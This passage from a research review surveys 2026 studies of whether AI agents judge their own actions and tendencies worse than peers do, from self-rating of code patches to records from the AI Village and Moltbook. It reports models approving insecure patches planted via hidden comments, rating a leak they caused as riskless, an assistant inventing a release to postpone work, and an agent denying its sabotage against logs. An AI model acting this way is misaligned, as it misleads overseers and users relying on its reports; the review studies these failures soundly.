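A peer might also have an advantage if models can take another agent's point of view more easily than their own. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested this with a game about who knows what. The model plays one of four characters, in two teams of two. It reads a story in which characters enter and leave a room and move objects between containers, then learns which character will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before the character answers, the model can ask somebody what the container holds or tell somebody, which loses half a point, or pass without losing anything.

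In one story, the teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves. Another player moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. If the teammate has to say what is in the bag, the model should tell them about the ball. In the task about the model's own knowledge, the model's character puts a stapler in the bag and leaves while others, including its teammate, stay in the room. Somebody may have changed the contents since, so the model should ask its teammate. Each task also includes stories in which the character already knows the answer and the model should pass. Always choosing the same action would score 50%.

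Ackerman tested 28 models. When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The best recent ones matched human players at judging what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at judging what it knew itself. Written reasoning removed much of this difference, and several recent models then reached human level on both.

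Two further experiments help to explain the failure. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each character knew, a group of the more successful models scored 91.9% on the self-knowledge task, up from 53.2%, so they evidently understood the rules. When Ackerman kept the story but asked six models only to say what each character knew, they were right 95.0% of the time about the teammate and 61.5% about themselves, so the difficulty was not in turning knowledge into a move.

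But the two tasks also differ in what the story tells the model. The story describes events that the teammate misses, but leaves out those that the model's own character misses, because the model sees only what its character sees. To judge its own character, the model has to allow for a change that nobody has mentioned, so its failure may have more to do with unmentioned events than with judging itself. Retelling the same events from the teammate's position, and asking whether the teammate's information could be out of date, would help to settle this.

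In either case, the task concerns a state of knowledge rather than a habit. Anyone who left the room would lack the same information, so the right answer is the same for every model, and a model can work it out from the story without knowing how it tends to behave. Ackerman also limits the finding to knowledge, belief and ignorance, and leaves open whether it extends to intentions or desires.

### Learning an opponent's tendencies from play

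Blandfort and Pawar's outside analyst received a list of the models' measured rates. An agent that works alongside another has to infer such rates from what it sees. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests how well models do this in a simple version of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse.

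The models played against programs rather than other language models. Some programs followed simple rules, such as repeating a winning choice and switching after a loss. Others learned from the model's choices and adapted. Because Xie and colleagues had the programs' rules, they knew the exact probability of every opponent move and could score the models' predictions separately from the models' play.

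Better play did not require accurate predictions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on good moves against one adaptive opponent raised its average result from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Another version, which also learned to write out the opponent's strategy and next move, improved in both roles too. But its predictions on recorded matches were typically off by about 36 percentage points, compared with about 23 for always answering 50%.

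A good move depends only on which option is more likely. A seeker makes the same move whether it thinks the opponent has a 55% or a 95% chance of choosing the first option. An agent can therefore cooperate smoothly with the support agent, or compete well against it, and still give an engineer a poor estimate of how often the support agent does something.

Inferring the opponent's tendencies from the history of play was harder than using a description of them. After Qwen was trained on the exact probabilities, its predictions were typically off by 11 points when it had a description of the type of opponent, and by 23 points when it had only the history. Further training, with the description left out of half the examples, reduced the error, though not for every opponent.

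GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference. When it had only the history, its estimates of what the opponent expected it to do were less accurate than always guessing 50%. In a separate test, it chose the best move in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate, and in 96.3% when the researchers supplied the correct one. So the model acted on good information about an opponent when it had it. However, the test covers only six matches, and the model could have used a very simple rule to turn the supplied figure into a move.

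These opponents may also be harder to learn to predict than an ordinary colleague. The adaptive ones change as they play, whereas the support agent may give way at much the same rate all month. A model also has little reason to expect a program to act as the model itself would, though that might be a useful guess about another agent built on a similar model.

### Predicting a partner's next action

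*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) suggests that some agents expect others to act as they would themselves. Models controlled two agents, one in the role of a robot and one in the role of a human, and each agent predicted what the other would do next. Sharing information helped them predict the type of action much more than which object the partner would act on. The paper's proposed explanation is self-projection, meaning that once both agents believe the same things about the objects, one can predict the other by considering what it would do in the same position. Google's Gemini seemed to do this more than the Llama models. Models that were better at the task were not necessarily better at predicting their partner.

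Blandfort and Pawar's exam forecasts leaned towards the forecaster's own results in the same way. A peer report with this bias is partly a self-report, so it will be accurate when the two agents behave alike but leave out whatever is peculiar to the agent it describes.

Models do not always use their predictions of other players' moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments with a game in which two players want to choose the same event but prefer different ones. People usually learn to take turns, but GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round. Coordination improved when the prompt told the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

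The experiment closest to a direct comparison of self-prediction and partner prediction is in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, a cautious, neutral or risk-taking personality and then paired them. Each agent chose one of nine numbered locations, with higher numbers offering more food but greater danger from a predator. It first played alone for 120 rounds. In 60 further rounds, it predicted its partner's choice and then made its own, and the pair went to the midpoint between their two choices. Finally, the agent divided the credit or blame for the result between itself and its partner.

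The partners moved towards each other's preferences overall, as people do in the same game. Unlike people, though, the agents showed no detectable response to their partner's latest move. When dividing responsibility, agents chose an even split 74% of the time. They took slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 in people. Most of this difference came from the partner who had taken the greater risk, who on average claimed 66% of the credit but accepted 57% of the blame. After allowing for how far apart the partners' choices were, Okada and colleagues detected no relation between this bias and how much weight an agent gave its partner's preferences.

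The agents never forecast their own choices, so the experiment can't show whether they predict themselves or their partners better. To test this, the researchers could ask each agent after the solo rounds to forecast how both members of the pair would choose in later rounds. They would have to ask in a separate conversation, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that stating an intention can influence later behaviour in the same conversation. They would also have to show each agent its partner's assigned personality and record of solo play, or hide both agents' personalities from the forecasters. Otherwise an agent could predict itself by reading its own instructions, as Ethan apparently did.

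## Experiments that change only whose action it appears to be

Huang and Hadfi's subjects and observers had read different things, so the disagreement between them can't show whether agents favour themselves. Other researchers have removed that difference by showing a model the same piece of work twice, once as its own and once as somebody else's. If the model's judgement changes, the cause must be the apparent author or the way the prompt conveys it.

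### Rating a patch the model has just written

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly on code. Each model wrote code changes (patches) meant to fix reported bugs and rated how correct they were on a ten-point scale.

The researchers varied where the patch appeared. In the baseline, a user presented it in a new conversation without saying who wrote it. In another condition, the patch appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In a third, the model wrote the patch and rated it within a single reply.

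The programs' own tests showed which patches worked, so the ratings could be checked against them. The probability that a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was the model's previous reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one go. Guessing would give 0.5. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

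A model that rates its own patch in a new conversation is in the position of a peer. Since this peer and the author are the same model, greater ability can't explain why the peer judges the patch better. The comparison is among the clearest evidence that an agent can judge its own work worse than a peer would.

The bias also affected judgements of risk. Khullar and colleagues led models to write insecure patches by hiding comments in the code, disguised as instructions from its maintainers. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater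 length did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Self-produced and borrowed work

The bias was much weaker when another model had written the patch, even if the conversation presented it as the rater's own previous reply. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in that format. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch also made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. The full effect appeared only when the model had written the patch and saw it as its own earlier turn in the conversation.

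Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own answers, and that producing an answer acts as a commitment to it. They have not identified how this happens inside the model. The effect sometimes also appeared with work the models had not produced. When some computer actions that none of the models had taken were presented as their own, the models rated them as less risky. The models had also not written the essays about ethical dilemmas. When an essay was presented as their own, three of the ten models became more lenient on average and seven became harsher. Claude 3.5 Haiku shifted by 0.74 points in its own favour and Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points against itself.

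*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a weaker result, possibly because the errors were not the model's own. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that a model had generated, then had the same model look for them. On a 100-point score that combines errors found with false alarms, the model scored 28.6 in a new session and 27.1 in the session where it had done the work. The difference was not statistically significant, and Song could not verify all the records behind the comparison.

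*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) did find that models that corrected an error in a user's message often left the same error alone in their own output. The rate of this "blind spot" was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could recognise the errors but did not start looking for them. Khullar's models were already checking the work, because they had been asked to rate it, but they were still too lenient.

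### Labels without a recognisable author

A model may rate its own writing higher because it favours the style or because the writing is better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of style by having models judge choices instead of prose. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told who had made them.

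Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than the others' selections. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. Three judges scored their own selections lower than the others', so the average preference for their own selections across all ten was only 0.18 points. Adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge did not change that average, but also excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores reduced it to 0.003. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the preference differ between them found no reliable preference either.

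Questions with right answers need a different control. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, so it may vote for any plausible wrong one, including its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

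On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%. Subtracting the probability it gave to other models' wrong answers left 6.5 percentage points. About half of the earlier results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined were no longer statistically significant. Some preference remained, including 22.9 points for one Gemma 2 model.

Chae and colleagues then tested the effect of the label alone. They paired a judge model's own selection with another model's, choosing pairs that the judge had scored almost equally when it did not know who made them. They showed the judge each selection under each of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The labels did not name a model because its reputation could affect the scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude"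 had raised scores and "Gemini" had lowered them, whoever wrote the text.

All ten judges scored selections higher when these were labelled as their own. The label made an average difference of 0.43 points, while the true author made a difference of only 0.02. The table shows how much each label changed the scores from the judge's earlier, blind ones.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
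|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

The first six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each scored work about 0.3 points higher under their own label than under the other label. Compared with the blind scores, Opus raised scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered them for work labelled as another's. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label took away about 0.28, so most of the gap came from lower scores for work labelled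 as another's. The blind scores are only a reference point, because no story selection has a correct score.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

It is unclear why these labels mattered when Khullar's statements of authorship hardly did. One possibility is that Khullar's statements concerned insecure patches, whose faults a model can find in the code. The quality of a set of story ingredients is much more a matter of opinion, so a label may influence its score more.

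### Who gets the blame

People tend to blame their own lateness on traffic and a colleague's on laziness, a pattern psychologists call the actor–observer asymmetry. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for it. The tests used 200 records of failures written by GPT-5.1, which was instructed to leave the causes unclear. Half the failures were between a person and an agent, and half were between two agents.

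Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had acted and once as a reviewer of another agent. Each time, it had to blame either the agent or its circumstances, such as a vague request or conflicting demands. In one record, an agent asks another to "clean up the code". The second agent takes the request literally and deletes unused functions and imports, but the first had also wanted it to preserve how the program worked. A model could blame the vague request, or it could blame the second agent for not asking what the request meant.

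The table gives the percentage of records in which changing the role changed the verdict.

| Model | Person and agent: excuses itself, blames a peer | Person and agent: reverse | Two agents: excuses itself, blames a peer | Two agents: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
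| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

The models were far more likely to excuse themselves and blame a peer than to do the reverse. If they had merely been inconsistent, changes in the two directions would have been about equally common. In the records with two agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 blamed circumstances 61% of the time as the actor and 38% as the reviewer. GPT-5.1 was much more consistent when the other party was a person, and blamed the agent from both positions in 94% of those records.

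The prompts changed the model's job as well as the apparent author, and a reviewer might look for faults in anybody's work, including its own. Asking the model to review a record of its own actions would separate the effect of the job from the effect of authorship. The records have no correct verdict, so they can't show whether the actor or the reviewer was fairer.

The size of the asymmetry also seems to depend on the forced-choice format. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed which text a teenager had written, learned the correct answer, and explained their reasoning in their own words. Only 4 of 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up. DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, so having an audience may have affected the answers. Agents also made few excuses in Okada and colleagues' foraging game, where they took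 only slightly more credit than blame.

### Training the asymmetry away

Li and colleagues needed failures with known causes to train a model to attribute failures correctly. They used questions about financial reports and databases, which a system answers by retrieving evidence and then having an agent work out an answer from it. They attributed a failure to circumstances if the evidence was incomplete, and to the agent if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was still wrong.

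They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write down the verdict its role suggested, check it against the evidence, and settle on a cause. They first trained it on examples written by GPT-5.1, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following these steps, naming the right cause and getting the right answer.

After training, the share of cases in which the model excused itself and blamed a peer fell from 22.7% to 5.4% on the financial questions and from 22.2% to 10.2% on the database questions. The share in which it correctly identified the cause rose from 50.0% to 71.2% on the financial questions and from 35.4% to 61.4% on the database questions. Asking the untrained model to follow the same steps reduced the share of cases in which it excused itself and blamed a peer only to 14.1% and 15.6%, respectively.

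After training, the model still changed its answer depending on its role in 12.4% of the financial cases and 21.9% of the database cases. The accuracy figures combine the two roles, so they don't show whether the actor or the reviewer named the right cause more often. Separate figures would help show whether agents know themselves less well than their peers know them.

### How an unbiased peer can still be wrong

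A peer reviewer has no work of its own to defend, but it may judge too harshly. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met written requirements. On one set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain its objections and fix the code, it rejected 87.9%. Across the five models, about 14% of the explanations for wrong rejections relied on an unstated requirement.

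Reviewers can also make correct work worse. In one condition of *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), a reviewer running on a Mistral model replaced all 48 correct proposals it received, while one running on Qwen replaced none. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found inconsistent harshness in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which condemned a hypothetical person for statistical reasoning they had used themselves.

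Other model reviewers are too lenient. The two models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave higher scores than human reviewers and found only a small fraction of 145 planted errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the work roughly doubled the number of errors they found, so a peer's strictness depends partly on the engineer's instructions.

A peer may also lack information that the actor had. Suppose the support agent's instructions tell it to accept a customer's word about delivery dates, because the company's records are often out of date. A reviewer that sees only the transcripts may conclude that the agent gives in easily. Even if it counts the concessions correctly, it could predict too many concessions on questions about prices, where the instruction doesn't apply. The support agent has read the instruction, so it could predict its own behaviour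 more accurately.

*POIROT* (2026) offers some evidence that insiders have useful knowledge. When a team of agents failed at a task, its members voted privately on who was responsible. Their combined verdict was more accurate than a single outside model's in eight of nine set-ups. But the agents had shared their assessments and questioned one another before voting, and combining votes cancels some individual errors. Their advantage may therefore have little to do with what each agent knew about itself.

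### From single actions to tendencies

These studies concern judgements of single actions or pieces of work. Agents could plausibly misdescribe their tendencies for the same reasons, but this is an inference.

Suppose the support agent reads 100 of its own transcripts, and an independent scorer has found that the agent gave way in 40 of them. If the agent excuses 15 of those as reasonable concessions, it will report a rate of 25%. A strict peer might count all 40 and add 20 in which the agent was only being polite, for a rate of 60%. Their estimates would differ by 35 points even though both read the same transcripts, and the peer's would be further from the true rate of 40%.

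In Blandfort and Pawar's grid, the models could not make this kind of error because they received rates that the researchers had already counted. That may be why knowing whose record they were reading made no difference. The models' plain self-reports were biased in their own favour, as lenient judgements of one's own work would be, but the models had no particular action to excuse, so the bias may have a different cause.

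An experimenter could test the inference by asking models how often the agent gave way in transcripts that come without a count. The transcripts would be labelled as the model's own, as another agent's, or not at all. Meanwhile, the engineer can put the transcript into a new conversation without saying whose it is, rather than question the support agent at the end of its conversation with a customer. This avoids the condition in which Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias.

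## Records of agents that share a workspace or social network

Khullar and colleagues had models rate one piece of work at a time, but habits only show over many tasks. Several groups of agents have now worked or talked together in public for weeks or months, and they describe themselves and one another based on whatever they happen to have seen. Because hardly anyone has measured the behaviour they describe, these records are more useful for studying how such descriptions go wrong than for judging whose are more accurate.

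### Who sees what in the AI Village

The longest record comes from the AI Village, which the charity AI Digest has run since April 2025. Binksmith describes the set-up in *How the AI Village works*. Agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers each have a computer with internet access, and they share a group chat. AI Digest usually gives them a new goal every week, such as organising an event. Before each action, an agent receives basic instructions, the notes it has written for itself, recent chat messages, and its latest computer actions and thoughts.

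An agent therefore sees its own clicks but learns about other agents' clicks mainly from the chat. This gives it a fuller record of itself than its peers have, although it has to condense its notes as they grow. A peer's beliefs about the agent may just repeat what the agent has told the group.

### A week of mutual therapy

AI Digest's *Give each other therapy* describes a week in autumn 2025 when AI Digest asked the agents to help each other overcome their recurring problems. Each agent named one of its own faults and a "nudge" that the others could use to correct it. OpenAI's o3 said that it blamed platform bugs before trying simple checks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described a similar habit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put team harmony ahead of solving problems, and xAI's Grok 4 kept trying workarounds on its computer when it should have stopped.

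About an hour and a half into the first day, Grok pressed the Enter key more than 20 times without success. Claude Opus 4.1 told Grok that it was stuck in a loop, that this was the pattern they had identified, and that it should click the Go button instead. Grok stopped and called the episode "a classic persistence loop", but it fell into the same pattern dozens more times over the following days. On the fourth day, Grok made seventeen failed attempts to delete one letter from the subject line of an email, according to AI Digest's *Grok 4*.

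On the second day, Gemini got stuck and posted the same message 11 times in 17 minutes, saying it was waiting for GPT-5. It stopped immediately when Opus 4.1 asked what Gemini could do instead of waiting. By the end of the week, it had kept quiet for more than 175 minutes of the Village's three-hour day, although it occasionally announced that it was waiting silently.

### Knowing a tendency and noticing it in the act

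Grok had described its habit correctly but did not recognise it while it was happening. An agent can know a tendency, meaning it can say when asked how it usually behaves, without noticing that what it is doing now is an example. Forecasts and questionnaires test only whether an agent knows its tendencies.

Suppose the support agent correctly predicts that it will give way in 40 of 100 conversations, but flags only 4 of those 40 concessions as they happen. A peer that watches the conversations predicts 60, but flags 36 of the 40 with few false alarms. The engineer should use the agent's forecast to plan ahead, and the peer's flags to catch concessions before customers act on them.

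O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why*, a developer's account of working with a coding assistant, describes how the assistant admitted inventing a future release so that it could put off work. Within a day, it had postponed 11 of 15 problems found in a code review. The next morning it proposed releasing the software with seven known bugs, and cited the rule against postponing work as a reason. This is one person's experience with one agent, but it shows that an agent can use its knowledge of a habit to justify repeating it.

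Grok had described the pattern to the group earlier that day, and Opus referred back to it when it recognised that the pattern applied. Grok's case therefore doesn't show that Opus knew Grok better than Grok knew itself. Opus may have had an advantage only because it was not in the loop. *Self-Correction Bench* found that adding the word "Wait" led models to correct many errors they would otherwise have left alone, so perhaps any interruption would have helped Grok. The agents themselves proposed a mechanical alternative, changing approach whenever the same action failed twice. Nobody has compared such a rule with a message from a peer.

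Gemini's case is different because it had named blaming bugs as its fault, but not repeating messages. Opus may therefore have told it something it did not know about itself.

Recognising a habit may not be enough to stop it, either. Grok's attempts to delete the letter failed because it wrote the commands incorrectly, and it may not have known how to write them properly. AI Digest also reports that Grok agreed to 88% of 19 requests from other agents but followed through on only 58%. The other agents agreed to all 14 of Grok's requests and followed through on 86%. Agreeing to a request is a statement about one's own future behaviour, so these figures are a rare comparison of what Village agents said with what they later did. The samples are small, and we can't use them to separate poor self-knowledge from a habit of agreeing to everything.

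### Where the self-diagnoses came from

The account of the week calls the agents' self-diagnoses uncannily accurate, but the agents may have got them from people. A week earlier, an organiser had warned the agents that most of their supposed bugs were really misclicks, which is close to what o3 and Gemini later said about themselves. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* recounts that the project's staff had also told Gemini before then that it was mostly failing to click buttons. The agents could therefore have been right about themselves without any privileged access, by repeating what they had been told.

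The faults were also not very distinctive. When Opus 4.1 mentioned the habit of persisting too long, another agent replied that it had the same habit. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes Claude Opus 4.6 as writing that the hardest skill for an agent is stopping. There was no control in which the agents described AI agents in general, so Grok's self-report may fit Opus as well as it fits Grok.

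Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the account and judged the diagnoses accurate. AI Digest warns that the account may contain errors. An agent running on the same model joined the Village on the second day of the therapy week, so the writer was also describing a near-copy of itself.

AI Digest has released the full record to researchers who apply for access. The documentation for AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* advises them to treat the summaries as secondary, because the models that wrote them had no access to what happened inside the computer sessions. The figure of more than 20 key presses therefore probably comes from what the agents wrote, not from a count of Grok's actions. Opus's message mentions seven presses in the last minute, which is compatible with that figure but doesn't confirm it. The summary of Grok's stay also seems to misdate Grok's arrival. It gives day 107, but the same page gives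 18 August, which was day 139. The chat messages quoted in the summaries are better evidence than the summaries' own descriptions of events.

### When peers get it wrong

Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer and describes several mistaken peer reports. In one game, the agents built software together while secret saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the code. DeepSeek mistook uneven indentation in GPT-5's code for a coded message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. An organiser confirmed the failure was real, but the agents let their decision stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed technical problems.

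In the same game, a peer correctly reported what an agent had done, but the agent's confident denial overrode the report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having done so. Opus 4.6 produced the logs, but Sonnet kept denying it until other agents began to doubt the evidence. The agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information.

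These cases can't show how often peers are wrong, because they concern single acts and Kozobarich presumably chose them because they were striking. But they show that peers influence one another and defer to the agent they are describing. Tekofsky reports that the agents cheered each other's mistakes and that Gemini convinced the whole Village that its computers were malfunctioning. Another agent describing Gemini at that time would probably have repeated Gemini's explanation.

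Peers can also correct part of an error. By 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro believed that a hostile adversary was working against it through its computer. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how the organisers asked the other agents to help. The agents persuaded Gemini in nine minutes that there was no adversary, and the correction was still in its memory a week later. But Gemini then blamed bugs for everything, while the organisers thought it was mostly misclicking. Gemini had named this habit months earlier, during the therapy week.

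People who observe the agents make mistakes about them too. Tekofsky recalls that the agents once insisted a missing spreadsheet existed, while the staff thought the agents had imagined it. The spreadsheet did exist, but o3 had forgotten to name it. Kozobarich describes what seems to be the same incident and treats the document as imaginary. Anyone who scores the agents' descriptions will need to check the files as well as people's accounts.

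### The personality tests

In the week before the therapy, the agents took personality tests. According to AI Digest's *Take a bunch of personality tests!*, which Sonnet 4.5 also wrote, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.1 both tested as ENFJ, a Myers-Briggs type. Gemini tested as ENTJ, which differs only in favouring thinking over feeling. o3 gave a neutral answer to every question, and it finished one 181-question test by pasting in the web address of a results page for all-neutral answers.

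Tekofsky explained in an interview, Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, that the Claude models decided beforehand what their personality was, then picked the answers that would produce it. They could do this because they already knew the tests. Opus 4.1 got the same type again on a 375-question test, but this may show only that it stuck to its plan. Contreras's models also described themselves very consistently, yet their self-ratings were almost unrelated to human ratings.

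Gemini was the only agent that consulted its memory. It reasoned, for example, that it sometimes had bugs and so was not always organised. Tekofsky thinks Gemini did best, and its method was the soundest because it started from a record of what it had done. However, Gemini had written that record itself and had probably listed its own misclicks as bugs, so its self-report could still be wrong.

Tekofsky, recalling events from months earlier, says that the OpenAI models gave all neutral answers. But in the written account, GPT-5 scored in the 4th percentile for extraversion and the 99th for emotional stability, which neutral answers would be unlikely to produce. Neither source reports any test in which the agents rated each other.

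The agents later had to make their self-descriptions more distinctive. AI Digest's *Create and promote a “Which AI Village Agent Are You?” personality quiz!* describes how they built a quiz that matched people to agents by their scores on several traits. At first the agents' own profiles were almost identical, with an average similarity above 0.96, though this may be due to how similarity was calculated rather than to generic self-descriptions. If they used cosine similarity, a common measure, an agent with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 on two traits and another with 0.6 and 0.8 would have a similarity of 0.96, even though they rank the traits in opposite orders. To make the quiz work, and without any measurement of their behaviour to prompt the change, the agents allowed negative scores, which lowered the average similarity to 0.33.

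### Profiles and posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, offers far more data. Agents post, comment and vote in themed communities, and each can describe itself in a short profile. Researchers have compared these profiles with the agents' posts.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts from about 120,000 agents over 40 days. They measured the overlap in vocabulary between each agent's profile and its posts:

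overlap = number of different words found in both / number of different words found in either

The average was 2.3%. They also found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the topic of their profile.

The first figure is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because most profiles are a single short line. If a profile has ten different words and the agent's posts contain 400 different words, including all ten, the overlap is only 10/400, or 2.5%. Even comments shared only 3.2% of their vocabulary with the posts they answered.

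The second figure depends on where agents post. One general community held 63.4% of all posts, and it was the only one named in the code examples that Moltbook gave to agents. An agent that offers cooking help in its profile could post recipes in this general community and still count as never posting in a matching one. Most posts in the general community were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens, which reveal little about an agent's interests.

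Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, used a better control. Of the 148,335 agents in their dataset, 32,915 had profiles long enough to analyse. They used a language model to score how similar in meaning each profile was to each of the agent's posts and comments. They then shuffled the posts and comments among the agents and set a threshold that only 5% of the random pairings passed. With the real pairings, 5.83% of posts and 11.03% of comments passed.

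This comparison comes close to measuring self-advantage, which was almost zero for posts and small for comments. The advantage may be this small partly because the profiles are so alike. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology. Such a profile can be accurate and still fit thousands of other agents equally well. Automated token messages also made up 57.2% of the posts in Feng's dataset, and any that remained in the comparison would have weakened the match.

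The match also declined over time. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. After their most upvoted post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that fitted their profile less well than before. Feng and colleagues see this as a response to social reward. But similarity was already falling, so agents might have drifted without the upvotes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also studied Moltbook and found only modest drift, with no sign that agents adapted to feedback.

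A profile may not be a self-report, which is the main weakness of this evidence for the present question. 10a Labs (2026) explain in *When Agents Talk* that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. A profile may therefore state what the owner wanted, much like the personality that Huang and Hadfi assigned to Ethan. Owners may also describe their agents differently from themselves. Someone who calls themselves a founder on X could easily write "helpful AI assistant" for their agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents' profiles share almost no vocabulary with their owners' profiles on X, but this may not support their claim that agents invent their own identities.

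The agent may not have written the posts either. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an access key for Moltbook's software interface could post as any registered agent. A mismatch between a profile and posts may then reflect a difference between two people, or between a person and a model. A better test would be to ask each agent what it expected to write about in the coming week, ask another agent that had read its posts to predict the same thing, and compare both answers with what the first agent wrote.

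### Small communities and their stories

Some smaller groups do report that peers know agents better than the agents know themselves. Live in the Future's *9 AI Agents Spent a Week Interviewing Each Other* describes forum interviews in which agents questioned nine of the forum's most active members and posted 82 replies about them. The unsigned article concludes that peers diagnose an agent better than it diagnoses itself, because in seven of the nine interviews the subject agreed that a peer's observation was more precise than its own.

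This measures how often agents agreed with their peers rather than how often the peers were right, and agents agree easily. Tekofsky told Thing of Things that when she gave the Village an instruction, ten agents all praised the idea and changed direction at once. According to the article, every interview revealed something the subject had not recognised, but one of the nine subjects never turned up to its interview. Some of the agents' habits could have been checked. For example, one agent had posted the same question three times without remembering that it had asked before. Its peers could see all three posts, so their advantage here came from having a better record.

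The Plaiground is a small Discord server that began in January 2026 with two agents, Qu and Rada. Plaiground's *What Happens When AI Agents Talk to Each Other*, written by Qu, says that agents are "famously bad at noticing their own patterns" and that another agent catches them immediately. This claim repeats the group's own advertising, which offers agents "mutual blind spot detection". Its evidence consists of remarks such as one agent telling another that it kept hedging with a stock phrase. Anyone with the chat logs could check this remark by counting the phrase, but the article gives no count.

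Qu also reports that its description of itself changed after Rada kept asking whether it was true. If a peer has influenced an agent's self-report, agreement between that report and the peer's account of the agent is not independent evidence.

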